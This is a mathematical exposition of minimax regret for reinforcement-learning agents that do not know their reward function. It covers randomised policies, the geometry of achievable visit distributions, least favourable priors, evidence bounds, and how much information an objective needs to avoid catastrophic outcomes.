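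A hidden reward can be replaced with its expected value given what the agent has seen. Kosoy shows that this preserves the expected value of every policy but not the regret. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the replacement reward is ½ at every step, so the best possible total is 5 and every policy has zero regret. The agent does no better than before. Its regret is lower only because it is now compared with an agent that doesn't know the true rewards either.

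Her own solution is to restrict which reward functions are allowed. She defines an instrumental state by the probabilities of everything the agent could observe after any sequence of actions. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. This excludes the example above, where states worth 1 and 0 are indistinguishable. She also requires the reward function to be continuous, and the reward of a probabilistic mixture of states to be the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward function there is an experiment that is certain to end eventually and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where it began.

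An agent may have to accept a penalty to learn the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to turn on a monitor and see its rewards, but is penalized while the monitor is on. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and walk to the largest reward, which the agent receives whether or not it sees it. But the agent has to press the button first to discover that policy.

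An agent that can run an experiment may also still have large regret. Kosoy's bound assumes that no mistake does lasting damage and that the expected length of the experiment has a finite limit. She proves it for environments where the agent can see the states but may not know their rewards. For example, a robot sorting balls by weight can tell gold from silver by sight but doesn't know which is heavier until it tests them. Under these conditions, average regret over the agent's prior, scaled by 1 − γ, approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The main term of her bound shrinks slowly, in proportion to the cube root of (1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the horizon a hundred times longer but reduces this term by a factor of less than four. In the original hall, the bound would not apply even if the agent could see its rewards, because the doors lock and it would see them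 too late to change its choice.

The restriction also excludes some goals that people might reasonably give an agent. Kosoy considers a robot bodyguard that could save someone by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, every later outcome is the same instrumental state, so its reward can't depend on whether the person survives. Letting the reward depend on the person's survival would make the sacrifice rational, but it would also make the reward unlearnable again.

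In many problems, the agent observes rewards only some of the time. Research on monitored MDPs, which model such problems, classifies them by whether learning can succeed. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that a problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent cannot rule out. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as happens when the agent never observes any reward. These categories don't measure how much the agent might lose. With only (1, 0) and (0, 1) as candidates, the hall is unsolvable but not hopeless, since the coin is optimal for neither. Adding (1, 1) makes it hopeless, because every policy is optimal when the rooms are equal, but the minimax regret remains 0.45.

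A single reward that the agent can never observe makes a problem unsolvable only if it affects which policy is best. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the result without this condition. A hidden reward in the hall would do no harm, but a hidden reward in one of the rooms is enough. Suppose room A is known to pay 0.5 and room B pays an unknown amount between 0 and 1. The reward functions (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) are an opposed pair, so no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below one half. The same paper recommends assuming that unseen rewards have their lowest possible value, and calls the resulting policy minimax-optimal. Here that policy is "always A", which has a worst-case absolute regret of 0.45, compared with 0.225 for the coin. The paper's recommendation follows Wald's rule, and Savage's rule gives a different answer.

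### Is the negated reward a serious possibility?

The half bound may seem irrelevant in practice if it depends on people who always do the opposite of what they want. Nobody who saw the owner walk into room A would seriously suppose that she hates it.

This is a good reason to give the perverse explanation a very low probability, which is enough for an agent that maximises expected value. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the reward is (1, 0), its expected regret from entering room A is only 0.009. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, however, so a candidate reward with a one per cent probability counts as much as any other until someone removes it from the reward set.

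Removing perverse planners also leaves many opposed rewards, because ordinary motives can conflict completely in a particular situation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and calls rather than folds. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other within this hand, yet both versions of Alice are rational. Similarly, an owner who enters room A out of habit but would be happier in room B isn't perverse.

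More evidence can separate the two versions of Alice. An observer could see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, or look at how she reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her, one that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and another that estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Anyone reading them would know what she wanted, provided the variable names mean what they appear to mean. The observer could also ask her, but speech is part of behaviour, so the observer would have to assume that she is sincere.

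Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions specify what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which reward functions are more likely, and observation alone can't establish them. People often agree about what others want, which suggests that they share such assumptions but doesn't prove the assumptions true. The better justification comes from the concept of wanting. To say that someone wants a thing is partly to say that she tends to pursue it, so a planner that reliably produces the worst outcome for R is a reason to deny that R is her reward function. A designer who wants an agent to serve people's preferences in this ordinary sense can exclude the perverse planner as part of defining the task.

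This justifies only a weak assumption, for example that the owner does at least as well as someone choosing at random. That assumption is enough when there are only two rooms. If the owner always enters room A, then A must be at least as good as B, so the agent can enter A with no regret.

With three rooms, the assumption isn't enough. If the owner always enters A, it implies only that A is at least as good as the average of B and C. The rewards (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1) both satisfy this condition, yet they are negations of each other up to a constant. The assumption lowers the smallest worst-case proportional regret from two thirds to one half, which the agent achieves by copying the owner. To guarantee lower regret, the agent would need a stronger assumption about how well she chooses, such as that she never picks a room when a better one is available. That would reduce the regret to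 zero, but it would also rule out the possibility that she makes mistakes.

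## How large is the unavoidable loss in a given environment?

An agent that must choose between two locked rooms can limit its worst-case loss to half of the achievable value, which matches the lower bound from the pairing argument. In many environments, even the best policy has a larger worst-case loss. For proportional regret, the unavoidable loss depends only on how lopsided the achievable set is.

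### More than two rooms

Suppose the hall has n doors, each leading to a room that locks behind the agent, and the agent enters room i with probability pᵢ. Consider the n reward functions that give a reward of 1 in a single room and 0 everywhere else. When the reward is in room i, the best policy always enters that room and the worst never does, so the agent's proportional regret is 1 − pᵢ. The probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them is 1/n or less. The worst-case proportional regret of any policy is therefore at least 1 − 1/n.

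Entering each room with equal probability achieves this bound. Any reward function that doesn't treat all the rooms alike can be shifted and rescaled, without changing proportional regret, so that the best room has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0. The agent's expected reward is then the average over the rooms. This is at least 1/n because the best room alone contributes 1/n, so the agent loses at most 1 − 1/n of the gap between the best and worst rooms.

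An agent that always enters the same room risks the whole gap however many rooms there are, since that room may be the worst one. The figures for γ = 0.9 are:

| Number of rooms | Proportional regret, always the same room | Proportional regret, equal chances | Absolute regret, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent must reach each room with equal probability, which may require choosing actions with unequal probabilities. Suppose that one door leads to room A and the other to a corridor with doors to rooms B and C. An agent that chooses between doors with equal probability ends up in A half the time and in B and C a quarter of the time each, so its worst-case proportional regret is 3/4. It can lower this to 2/3 by entering the corridor two times out of three and still choosing equally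 between B and C. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that a policy that chooses actions uniformly isn't necessarily at the centre of the possible distributions over states.

### When does randomising help?

A coin toss lowers worst-case regret only because the reward function can't depend on the result. A randomised policy's worst-case regret is its average regret over tosses, maximised over reward functions. If the reward function could depend on the result, the regret would be maximised separately for each result and then averaged, giving 0.9 instead of 0.45 in the two-room hall.

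The true reward function is usually independent of the toss. For example, if the owner of the rooms already prefers one of them, the coin does not affect her preference. But independence fails, and the agent gains nothing by randomising, if someone can predict the agent's random number generator and arrange the rewards accordingly, or if the owner comes to dislike whichever room the agent has entered.

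Regan and Boutilier's guarantee also covers only expected value, and a single agent in the two-room hall still loses everything or nothing. Suppose a designer installs 1,000 agents in identical two-room buildings, all with the same unknown reward function. If each agent tosses its own coin, 500 of them, give or take a few dozen, will enter the better room. If they all follow a single toss, either all or none will enter it. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so minimax regret doesn't distinguish between them, though most designers would prefer the separate tosses.

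An agent can do all its randomising at the start by drawing a deterministic policy from a lottery and then following it. Oh and Kim (2012) describe the minimax-regret policy this way in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, and add that the lottery needs to include only policies that are optimal for at least one candidate reward function.

In some environments, the agent can hedge without randomising. Suppose there are two states, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the other. Only one state gives reward, and the agent doesn't know which. If it alternates between them, it spends about half its time in each, and its worst-case proportional regret approaches one half as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, alternating gives that state 52.6 per cent of the discounted time, out of a possible range of 10 to 100 per cent, and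 the worst-case proportional regret is 0.526. A fixed timetable that raises the first state's share to 55 per cent, the midpoint of that range, reduces the regret to exactly one half. The agent then collects its share of the reward on every run. In the locked-rooms example, the agent has to randomise because it can't divide its time.

Alternating works because its visit distribution lies in the middle of the achievable set, even though the policy is deterministic. Eysenbach and colleagues show that every corner of the achievable set is optimal under some reward function. Negating that reward function makes the same corner the worst choice, so every policy at a corner has a worst-case proportional regret of 1. They also note that some deterministic policies don't lie at corners.

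### Absolute regret as a radius

For rewards between 0 and 1, absolute regret has a simple geometric meaning. Compare a policy with visit distribution d to a competitor with visit distribution g. Under the reward function r, the competitor's advantage is

r·g − r·d = Σ r(s) × (g(s) − d(s)).

An adversary makes this as large as possible by setting r(s) to 1 wherever g(s) exceeds d(s) and to 0 everywhere else. The advantage is then the sum of all the amounts by which g exceeds d. Both distributions add up to one, so this sum equals the sum of the amounts by which d exceeds g, and each is half of the total difference:

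TV(d, g) = ½ × Σ |g(s) − d(s)|.

This quantity is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It follows that

worst-case regret(d) = max over g in D of TV(d, g)

minimax regret = min over d in D of max over g in D of TV(d, g).

The worst-case regret of a policy is its distance from the farthest point of the achievable set. The minimax regret is the radius of the smallest ball that covers the set and has its centre in the set, because the agent can only follow policies that exist. With three rooms and γ = 0.9, the achievable set is a triangle whose corners are 0.9 apart, and the policy that gives every room an equal chance is 0.6 from each corner.

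The triangle inequality gives a lower bound on the radius. Let g and h be the two points of the set that are farthest apart. The distances from any d to g and to h add up to at least the distance between g and h, so the larger one is at least half that distance. The minimax regret is therefore at least half the set's diameter. This is a geometric form of the bound that Everitt and colleagues proved, because the diameter is also the largest gap between the best and worst policies under any reward function in the interval. For the three rooms, the bound is 0.45, well below the true minimax regret of 0.6.

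Making the agent's actions less reliable reduces the absolute loss. If each of the three doors leads to the intended room with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two with probability 0.1, every distance in the triangle shrinks to 70 per cent of its former length, and the minimax regret falls from 0.6 to 0.42. As a proportion of the gap between the best and worst policies, the loss is still 2/3, because that gap shrinks by the same factor.

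### Proportional regret and asymmetry

For a policy d and a reward function r, write

top = best(r) − r·d

bottom = r·d − worst(r).

The proportional regret is top/(top + bottom). If top is s times bottom, this equals s/(1 + s), which increases with s. To find a policy's worst-case proportional regret, it is therefore enough to find the largest ratio of top to bottom over all reward functions.

The largest ratio of top to bottom over all r is the smallest factor s by which the achievable set must be enlarged around the point d to contain its own reflection through d. The reflection moves every point to the same distance on the opposite side of d, so in the direction of r it extends beyond d by an amount proportional to bottom. The original set extends by an amount proportional to top, and the enlarged set extends s times as far. One convex set contains another exactly when it extends at least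 as far in every direction, so the enlarged set contains the reflection exactly when bottom is at most s times top for every r. Replacing r with its negation exchanges top and bottom, so this is the same as requiring top to be at most s times bottom for every r.

The best policy is the point d for which this enlargement is smallest. Geometers call the resulting number the Minkowski asymmetry of the set. Brandenberg and König (2013), in *Sharpening Geometric Inequalities using Computable Symmetry Measures*, define it as the factor by which a convex set must grow before it can contain a shifted copy of its mirror image. They also prove that the point around which this works always lies inside the set. That matters here because only the points of the achievable set belong to policies. With s as the Minkowski asymmetry of the achievable set,

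minimax proportional regret = s/(1 + s).

The derivation requires total uncertainty because r must be able to point in any direction, but the width of the interval containing the rewards again makes no difference.

Let k be the dimension of the achievable set, meaning the number of independent directions in which the agent can change its visit distribution. For n locked rooms, k is n − 1 because the last probability follows from the others. Brandenberg and König state the known result that s lies between 1 and k, inclusive. It equals 1 only if the set is centrally symmetric, meaning that reflection through some point leaves it unchanged. It equals k only if the set is a simplex, a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

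The unavoidable proportional loss is therefore exactly one half when the achievable set is centrally symmetric, and greater than one half in every other environment where the agent has a real choice. For a k-dimensional simplex it is k/(k + 1), which gives 1 − 1/n for the n rooms. This is the largest value for any achievable set of that dimension, and only a simplex reaches it. In the symmetric case, the policy at the centre loses exactly half of the gap under every reward function that makes some policies better than others.

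*Banach-Mazur distance and related methods of comparing convex bodies* (2026) points out that stretching or skewing a set doesn't change its Minkowski asymmetry. This is why the unreliable doors, which only shrank the triangle, didn't change the proportional loss. The corridor also changes the distances, since an agent that ends up in B or C spends some of its discounted time getting there, but the three possible destinations still form a triangle, so the loss is 2/3.

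### Why the loss never exceeds k/(k + 1)

The upper limit holds because the centroid (centre of mass) of a k-dimensional convex set divides every chord through it in a ratio of at most k to 1. In a triangle, for example, the centroid divides each line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side in the ratio 2 to 1, and it divides no chord more unevenly.

Let c be the centroid of the achievable set, and let g be the best visit distribution for some reward function r. Draw a line from g through c, and let h be the point where it leaves the set on the other side. The part of the chord from g to c is at most k times as long as the part from c to h. Value changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so

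best(r) − r·c ≤ k × (r·c − r·h) ≤ k × (r·c − worst(r)).

The second step holds because h cannot have a lower value than the worst policy. So top is at most k times bottom, and the proportional regret of c is at most k/(k + 1). Since c lies in the achievable set, some policy produces it.

*The Generalized Minkowski Functional with Applications in Approximation Theory* credits the fact about centroids to Hermann Minkowski in two and three dimensions and to Johann Radon in general. Feldman (2026) gives a full proof in *Arranging convex bodies for maximum intersection volume* by comparing the set with a cone. The proof divides the set into parallel slices and takes the (k − 1)th root of each slice's volume. In a cone, this root grows in proportion to the distance from the tip. In any other convex set, it is a concave function of position, so a set with the same height and total volume as the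 cone has more of its volume towards the tip. Its centroid is therefore at least as far from the base as the cone's, which lies 1/(k + 1) of the way up. Because this holds in every direction, the set covers its reflection through the centroid when it is enlarged k times about that point, which is equivalent to the statement about chords.

The number of candidate reward functions also limits the loss. With m candidates, the agent can pick one at random and follow its optimal policy. It has at least a 1/m chance of picking the true function, so its proportional regret is at most 1 − 1/m in any environment. This gives a second proof of the general limit. For each reward function, the visit distributions with a proportional regret of at most k/(k + 1) form a closed convex set. Any k + 1 of these sets share a point, by the argument above with m = k + 1. Because the sets lie in k dimensions, Helly's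 theorem, a standard result in convex geometry, implies that all of them share a point. That point is a visit distribution that meets the limit under every reward function.

The centroid guarantees a proportional regret of at most k/(k + 1), but it isn't always the best policy when the set is neither symmetric nor a simplex. Brandenberg and König show that linear programming can find the asymmetry and the best centre in polynomial time, given either the corners of the set or the linear inequalities that define it. If rewards may depend on actions as well as states, the flow equations for d(s, a) provide those inequalities. An agent under total uncertainty can then compute its minimax proportional regret without listing its deterministic policies, which may be exponentially many.

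### Different distances, different centres

Minimizing absolute regret and minimizing proportional regret can lead to different policies for the same achievable set. Suppose the hall has reliable doors to rooms A and B and a third door that leads to room C with probability 0.2 and to A or B with probability 0.4 each. The policy that minimizes absolute regret tosses a fair coin to choose between the two reliable doors. Its visit distribution is at distance 0.45 from those of "always A" and "always B" and 0.18 from that of "always the third door". The minimax regret is 0.45, exactly half the diameter.

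This policy never reaches room C. If only room C has any reward, the policy earns none, so its proportional regret is 1. The achievable set is a triangle, so the minimax proportional regret is 2/3, which the agent achieves by using each door a third of the time. Under proportional regret, missing room C counts as a total loss even though no policy can reach it more than one time in five.

The difference between the two measures is bounded, however. A policy with a proportional regret of at most s/(1 + s) under every reward function has an absolute regret of at most that fraction of the largest gap. The minimax absolute regret therefore lies between half the diameter and s/(1 + s) times the diameter. A centrally symmetric achievable set therefore has a minimax absolute regret of exactly half its diameter, but the example with the third door shows that the converse is false. Brandenberg and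 König prove the corresponding inequality between radius and diameter for any distance that comes from a norm.

Research on agents that practise before they receive a task uses yet another centre. Eysenbach and colleagues study algorithms that learn a collection of policies, called skills, without any reward function. The algorithms choose skills that lead to states as distinguishable as possible, by maximising the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average visit distribution of these skills is the centre of the smallest ball that covers the achievable set. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

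KL(g, d) = Σ g(s) × ln(g(s)/d(s)).

They describe this centre as the best starting point for an agent that will learn its reward function later. The agent then moves from its starting distribution to a new one, and its total loss is its remaining regret plus the divergence between the two distributions. Their theorem allows rewards of any size, and when rewards are very large, stopping even slightly short of an optimal policy adds more regret than it saves in divergence. In the worst case, the agent therefore moves all the way to an optimal policy, and its loss is the full divergence between its starting distribution and that policy's distribution.

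The result doesn't carry over to an agent that never learns its reward, because the radius measures the penalty for adapting, not the loss from failing to adapt. In the hall with n rooms, the centre is again the policy that gives each room an equal chance, but the radius is 0.9 × ln n, which grows without limit, while proportional regret never exceeds 1. The Kullback–Leibler centre uses the unreliable third door about 1.3 per cent of the time, whereas the minimax policy never uses it under absolute regret and uses it a third of the time under proportional regret. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their form of adaptation is idealised, since it assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly.

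*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's choices can determine its future state, and proves that empowerment equals the same Kullback–Leibler radius. Greater empowerment does not always mean a higher average return. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can start from a state where it can reliably reach either of two end states, or from one where it can aim at any of three but often misses. The first start has greater empowerment, but if the agent learns a randomly drawn reward function and then picks its best skill, the second gives the higher average return.

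They also construct environments with continuous states in which empowerment grows without limit while the choice of skill makes almost no difference to reward. The agent can tell apart the places these skills lead to, but the places are so close together that any smoothly varying reward function gives them nearly the same value. The total variation distance between the skills is still large, because total uncertainty includes reward functions that jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring places. A designer who knows that the true reward varies smoothly should exclude those functions from the reward set, and the unavoidable loss will then be much smaller than the radius suggests.

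### Ten switches

An agent's unavoidable loss can depend more on the form of the possible reward functions than on the number of options. Suppose the agent permanently sets ten switches, each on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations.

Under total uncertainty, each configuration is a separate state that may have any reward, so the problem is the same as the hall example with 1,024 rooms. The achievable set is a simplex of dimension 1,023, and the minimax proportional regret is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. Setting each switch by its own coin toss achieves this regret because it makes every configuration equally likely. This is only slightly better than committing to one configuration, which has a worst-case proportional regret of 1.

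Now suppose the agent knows that each switch has a fixed but unknown worth, positive or negative, and that the reward of a configuration is the sum of the worths of the switches that are on. The value of a policy then depends only on ten numbers, the probabilities that each switch is on. The argument about asymmetry applies to the set of possible values of these numbers, which is a ten-dimensional cube. The cube is symmetric about its midpoint, so the minimax proportional regret is 0.5. The agent achieves this by tossing a fair coin for each switch. The best configuration turns on the switches with positive worth and the worst turns on those with negative worth, so their values add up to the sum of all the worths. The coin tosses earn half of that sum on average, which is midway between the best and worst values.

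The agent has the same 1,024 options in both cases, and the cube has as many corners. But each corner of the cube has an opposite, and the centre lies halfway between them. Knowing that the rewards add up, but not which switches are good or bad, reduces the unavoidable loss from 99.9 per cent of the gap to 50 per cent.

Giving one of the ten switches a third position would raise the loss to 2/3. When rewards add up over separate choices, the numerator and denominator of the loss are each sums over the choices, so their ratio can't exceed the largest ratio for a single choice. The choice with the largest ratio therefore determines the loss. To keep the loss at 2/3, the agent must give each position of the three-way switch an equal chance, but it can turn on each of the other nine with any probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Brandenberg and König illustrate the same effect with a triangular prism,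 which has a line of best centres.

If rewards can depend on how switches combine, most of the benefit disappears. Suppose the reward is the number of pairs of switches, out of 45, that are in the same position. The maximum is 45, when every switch is on, and the minimum is 20, when five are on and five are off. Setting each switch by an independent coin toss matches 22.5 pairs on average, which loses 22.5 out of the gap of 25 between maximum and minimum, or 90 per cent. No policy can do better if the agent doesn't know which positions of different switches count as the same. Swapping "on" and "off" for any selection of switches gives another reward function of the same kind with the same gap. Averaged over all such swaps, every configuration matches 22.5 pairs, so every policy has an average proportional regret of 0.9 and a worst case at least that high.

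When the rewards add up, the agent can toss a coin once instead of ten times and turn every switch on or every switch off, because each switch is still on with probability one half. But if the reward can belong to a whole configuration, the agent could miss all of it with a single toss, because 1,022 configurations have no chance of occurring. Ten separate tosses are minimax-optimal in both cases, so an agent that doesn't know whether the rewards add up can use them without weakening its guarantee.

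## What methods prove such bounds, and how does evidence weaken them?

The formula s/(1 + s) gives the unavoidable loss only under total uncertainty. If the agent can rule out some reward functions, or has seen evidence about the true one, the loss may be smaller. Lower bounds for these cases use the same fact as the pairing argument, that an average of regrets never exceeds the largest one.

### Rewards that conflict only partly

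The original argument pairs a reward function with its negation, but any two candidates r and r′ will do. A policy with visit distribution d has an average regret over the two of

½ × (best(r) + best(r′) − (r + r′)·d).

No policy can make the last term larger than best(r + r′), the largest total that a single policy can earn from both reward functions. So

worst-case regret(d) ≥ ½ × (best(r) + best(r′) − best(r + r′)).

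If r′ is −r, the two rewards cancel in the last term and the bound is half the gap between the best and worst policies, as before. If one policy is optimal for both rewards, the bound is zero.

Suppose an agent chooses among three options, whose values are (1, 0, 0.8) under one reward function and (0, 1, 0.8) under the other. The best value under each function is 1, and the third option has the largest sum of values across the two functions, 1.6. The bound is therefore ½ × (1 + 1 − 1.6) = 0.2. The third option has a regret of 0.2 under either function, which equals the bound, so it is minimax-optimal. Without it, the agent's best strategy would be a coin toss between the first two, with a regret of 0.5.

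The bound isn't always attainable. If the third option is worth 0.9 under the first function and 0.5 under the second, the largest sum is 1.4 and the bound is 0.3. Always choosing the third option gives a regret of 0.5 under the second function. The best policy chooses it with probability 5/7 and the second option with probability 2/7, which gives a regret of about 0.357 under both functions.

Weighting the reward functions unequally closes this gap. With weights of 5/14 on the first function and 9/14 on the second, the second and third options tie with a weighted value of about 0.643, and the first option does worse. The best value under each function is 1, so every policy has a weighted average regret of at least 0.357.

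### Averages over many rewards

The same idea works for any number of candidates. Let β be a prior, which gives each reward function r a probability β(r), and let r̄ be the average reward function under β. Value is linear in the reward function, so the average regret of a policy is Σ β(r) × best(r) − r̄·d. The policy that is best for r̄ makes this as small as possible, and therefore

minimax regret ≥ Σ β(r) × best(r) − best(r̄).

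The right-hand side is what an agent with prior β would gain on average by learning the true reward function before choosing. Decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information.

Using more than two candidate reward functions can give a larger lower bound. An agent that faces only two can toss a coin between their optimal policies, so no proof based on two candidates can show a loss above half of the largest gap. With three locked rooms and γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.45. A proof can instead give equal probability to three reward functions, each of which puts a reward of 1 in a different room. The best value is 0.9 under each of them, but their average gives every room a reward of 1/3, so its best value is 0.3. The resulting bound is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the minimax regret.

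A least favourable prior is one that makes this bound as large as possible. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove two facts that show how much it can achieve. The first is that a policy's worst-case regret equals its largest average regret over all priors. An average can't exceed the maximum, and a prior can put all its weight on the worst candidate. The second is a minimax theorem for finitely many MDPs with a finite horizon:

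max over priors of (min over policies of average regret) = min over policies of (max over priors of average regret).

By the first fact, the right-hand side is the minimax regret. The left-hand side is the lower bound from a least favourable prior, so that bound is exact. The proof treats a randomised policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies and a prior as a probability distribution over MDPs. Average regret is linear in both distributions, so the standard theorem on two-player zero-sum games applies.

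In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, the agent knows the reward function and must learn the transitions. The argument also works when the agent knows the transitions and must learn the reward function, because average regret is linear in both the visit distribution and the prior. Total uncertainty allows infinitely many reward functions, but a fixed policy's regret is largest at one of the finitely many functions that use only the two ends of the interval. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to infinite families of MDPs. The extension requires the unknown parameter to lie in a compact set, such as a closed interval, and the regret to be bounded and continuous in the parameter.

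The equality between minimax regret and worst-case Bayesian regret gives a way to prove upper bounds. If for every prior there is a policy with average regret of at most K, then the minimax regret is also at most K. For an agent that chooses among n actions for T rounds and sees the rewards it receives, this gives a bound of order √(n × ln n × T), which exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of √(ln n).

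If the achievable set has dimension k, Helly's theorem implies that some k + 1 of the candidate reward functions have the same minimax regret as the full set. A least favourable prior therefore needs at most k + 1 reward functions, which is two in the example with two rooms and three in the one with three rooms.

Finding the least favourable prior is not enough by itself to identify the minimax policy. With equal probabilities on (1, 0) and (0, 1), "always A" does as well on average as any other policy, but its worst-case regret is 0.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the minimax policy may have to mix several policies that are optimal for the least favourable prior, as the 5/7 and 2/7 mixture in the earlier example does. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, had already described the choice of prior as a game against Nature and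 looked for an equalising policy, one that does equally well whatever Nature chooses. If a policy is optimal for some prior and has the same regret under every candidate reward function, it must be minimax-optimal, because its worst-case regret equals its average regret under that prior and no policy has a lower average.

The least favourable prior can differ from the uniform prior. For an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions with unknown success rates, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the worst prior at γ = 0.9 puts slightly more weight on rates near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. In tests with sets of 16 MDPs, the best policy for the uniform prior had a much larger worst-case regret than the minimax policy.

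The method also depends on comparing the agent with the best policy for the *true* reward function. If the benchmark is instead the best policy for the prior, an agent that knows the prior can match it, so every prior gives a lower bound of zero. The worst-case regret can still be positive, in which case the minimax equality fails.

### Evidence before the choice

So far the agent has had to choose without any evidence. Suppose that it now sees some evidence x before it commits to a policy, and that x has probability P(x) if the reward function is r and Q(x) if it is −r. Let f(x) be the proportional regret, under r, of the policy that the agent chooses after seeing x. Under −r the same policy has a proportional regret of 1 − f(x). The expected regrets are

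under r: Σ P(x) × f(x)

under −r: 1 − Σ Q(x) × f(x),

and they add up to

1 − Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) × f(x).

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, like the rewards in the formula for absolute regret, the sum in this expression is at most the total variation distance TV(P, Q). The larger of the two regrets is at least their average, so

worst-case proportional regret ≥ ½ × (1 − TV(P, Q)).

This argument is Le Cam's two-point method. The bound is one half again when the evidence has the same distribution under both reward functions (distance 0), and it falls to 0 when the evidence is always enough to distinguish them (distance 1).

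For example, the agent in the hall may ask which room is better and get an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time. The answer "A" has probability 0.9 under one reward function and 0.1 under the other, so the distance is 0.8 and the bound is 0.1. An agent that follows the answer enters the wrong room one time in ten, so it reaches the bound exactly.

More answers help only if their errors are at least partly independent. In the last column below, there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser has misunderstood the question, in which case every answer is wrong.

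| Number of answers | Lowest worst-case proportional regret, independent errors | Lowest worst-case proportional regret, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.1 |

With independent errors, the agent gets these values by following the majority. With a shared error, the later answers only repeat the first.

The agent must also know something about how reliable the answers are. An adviser who is 90 per cent accurate under r produces the same distribution of answers as one who is 10 per cent accurate under −r. If the accuracy could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, the agent cannot tell these cases apart, and the bound returns to one half, as it does for an owner who may be perverse. Knowing that the accuracy is at least 70 per cent reduces the smallest worst-case regret to 0.3.

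One-sided evidence can leave a larger loss than the bound suggests. Suppose an alarm sounds half the time under r and never under −r. The distance is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.25, but the agent can't guarantee a loss below 1/3. It achieves 1/3 by following r if it hears the alarm, and otherwise following r with probability 1/3. Weighting r and −r equally again gives too weak a bound, but a prior that puts probability 2/3 on r proves the exact value.

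### Why a wrong objective can be worse than none

Accurate evidence can still leave high regret if it contains too few bits. Suppose a designer knows the reward function for the ten switches from the previous section, which have 1,024 configurations, but the agent doesn't. An m-bit message from the designer lets the agent narrow the best configuration down to a group of 1,024/2ᵐ. Choosing at random from that group gives a worst-case proportional regret of 1 − 2ᵐ/1,024. Nine bits reduce the regret to one half, and ten reduce it to zero because they are enough to identify the best configuration.

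Ten bits are enough only because the designer knows that the agent can produce every configuration. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The designer writes an objective, and the agent then learns its environment completely and maximises that objective. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only outcomes, so the designer can't simply reward the agent for doing nothing.

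They judge the result against two baselines. The first is the best average value a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward function. The second is the best average value from fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. They expect the second to be far lower. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of a random network would rearrange the world to do so, and the result would probably be worthless to people.

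Suppose a larger version of the hall example has 1,001 places, numbered at random. The hall is worth 0.8, one room is worth 1 and the other 999 rooms are worth 0. An agent that presses buttons at random opens a door only one time in a hundred, so it nearly always stays in the hall and earns about 0.79. A capable agent can go anywhere, but if its objective favours a number unrelated to the true rewards, it earns less than 0.002 on average.

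This can't happen on average when r and −r are equally likely, because all policies are then equally good. The difference between the baselines comes from assuming that the situations an incompetent agent stays in are much better than most of those a competent agent could bring about. That is plausible for a robot in a human home, but it is knowledge about the reward function, which an agent under total uncertainty doesn't have.

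### How many bits does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold a, which lies between the two baselines. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the objective must contain about the true reward function for the average value to reach a:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))].

Here b is the average reward from optimising an uninformed objective, plus half the reward's standard deviation. The quantity p is the chance that an agent that knows its environment achieves the one outcome it aims for, averaged over environments and then maximised over outcomes.

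The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.

The proof starts by ranking outcomes according to the objective. On average, the agent can reach the outcome at any given rank with probability at most p, so its average value is at most the average true reward of roughly the first 1/p outcomes. To reach the threshold, the agent needs those outcomes to have an average reward of at least a, whereas outcomes picked without information average at most b. The expression in square brackets is the least information per outcome that can produce this improvement. Because the rewards are independent, information about one outcome doesn't help with the next, so the amounts required for each outcome add up.

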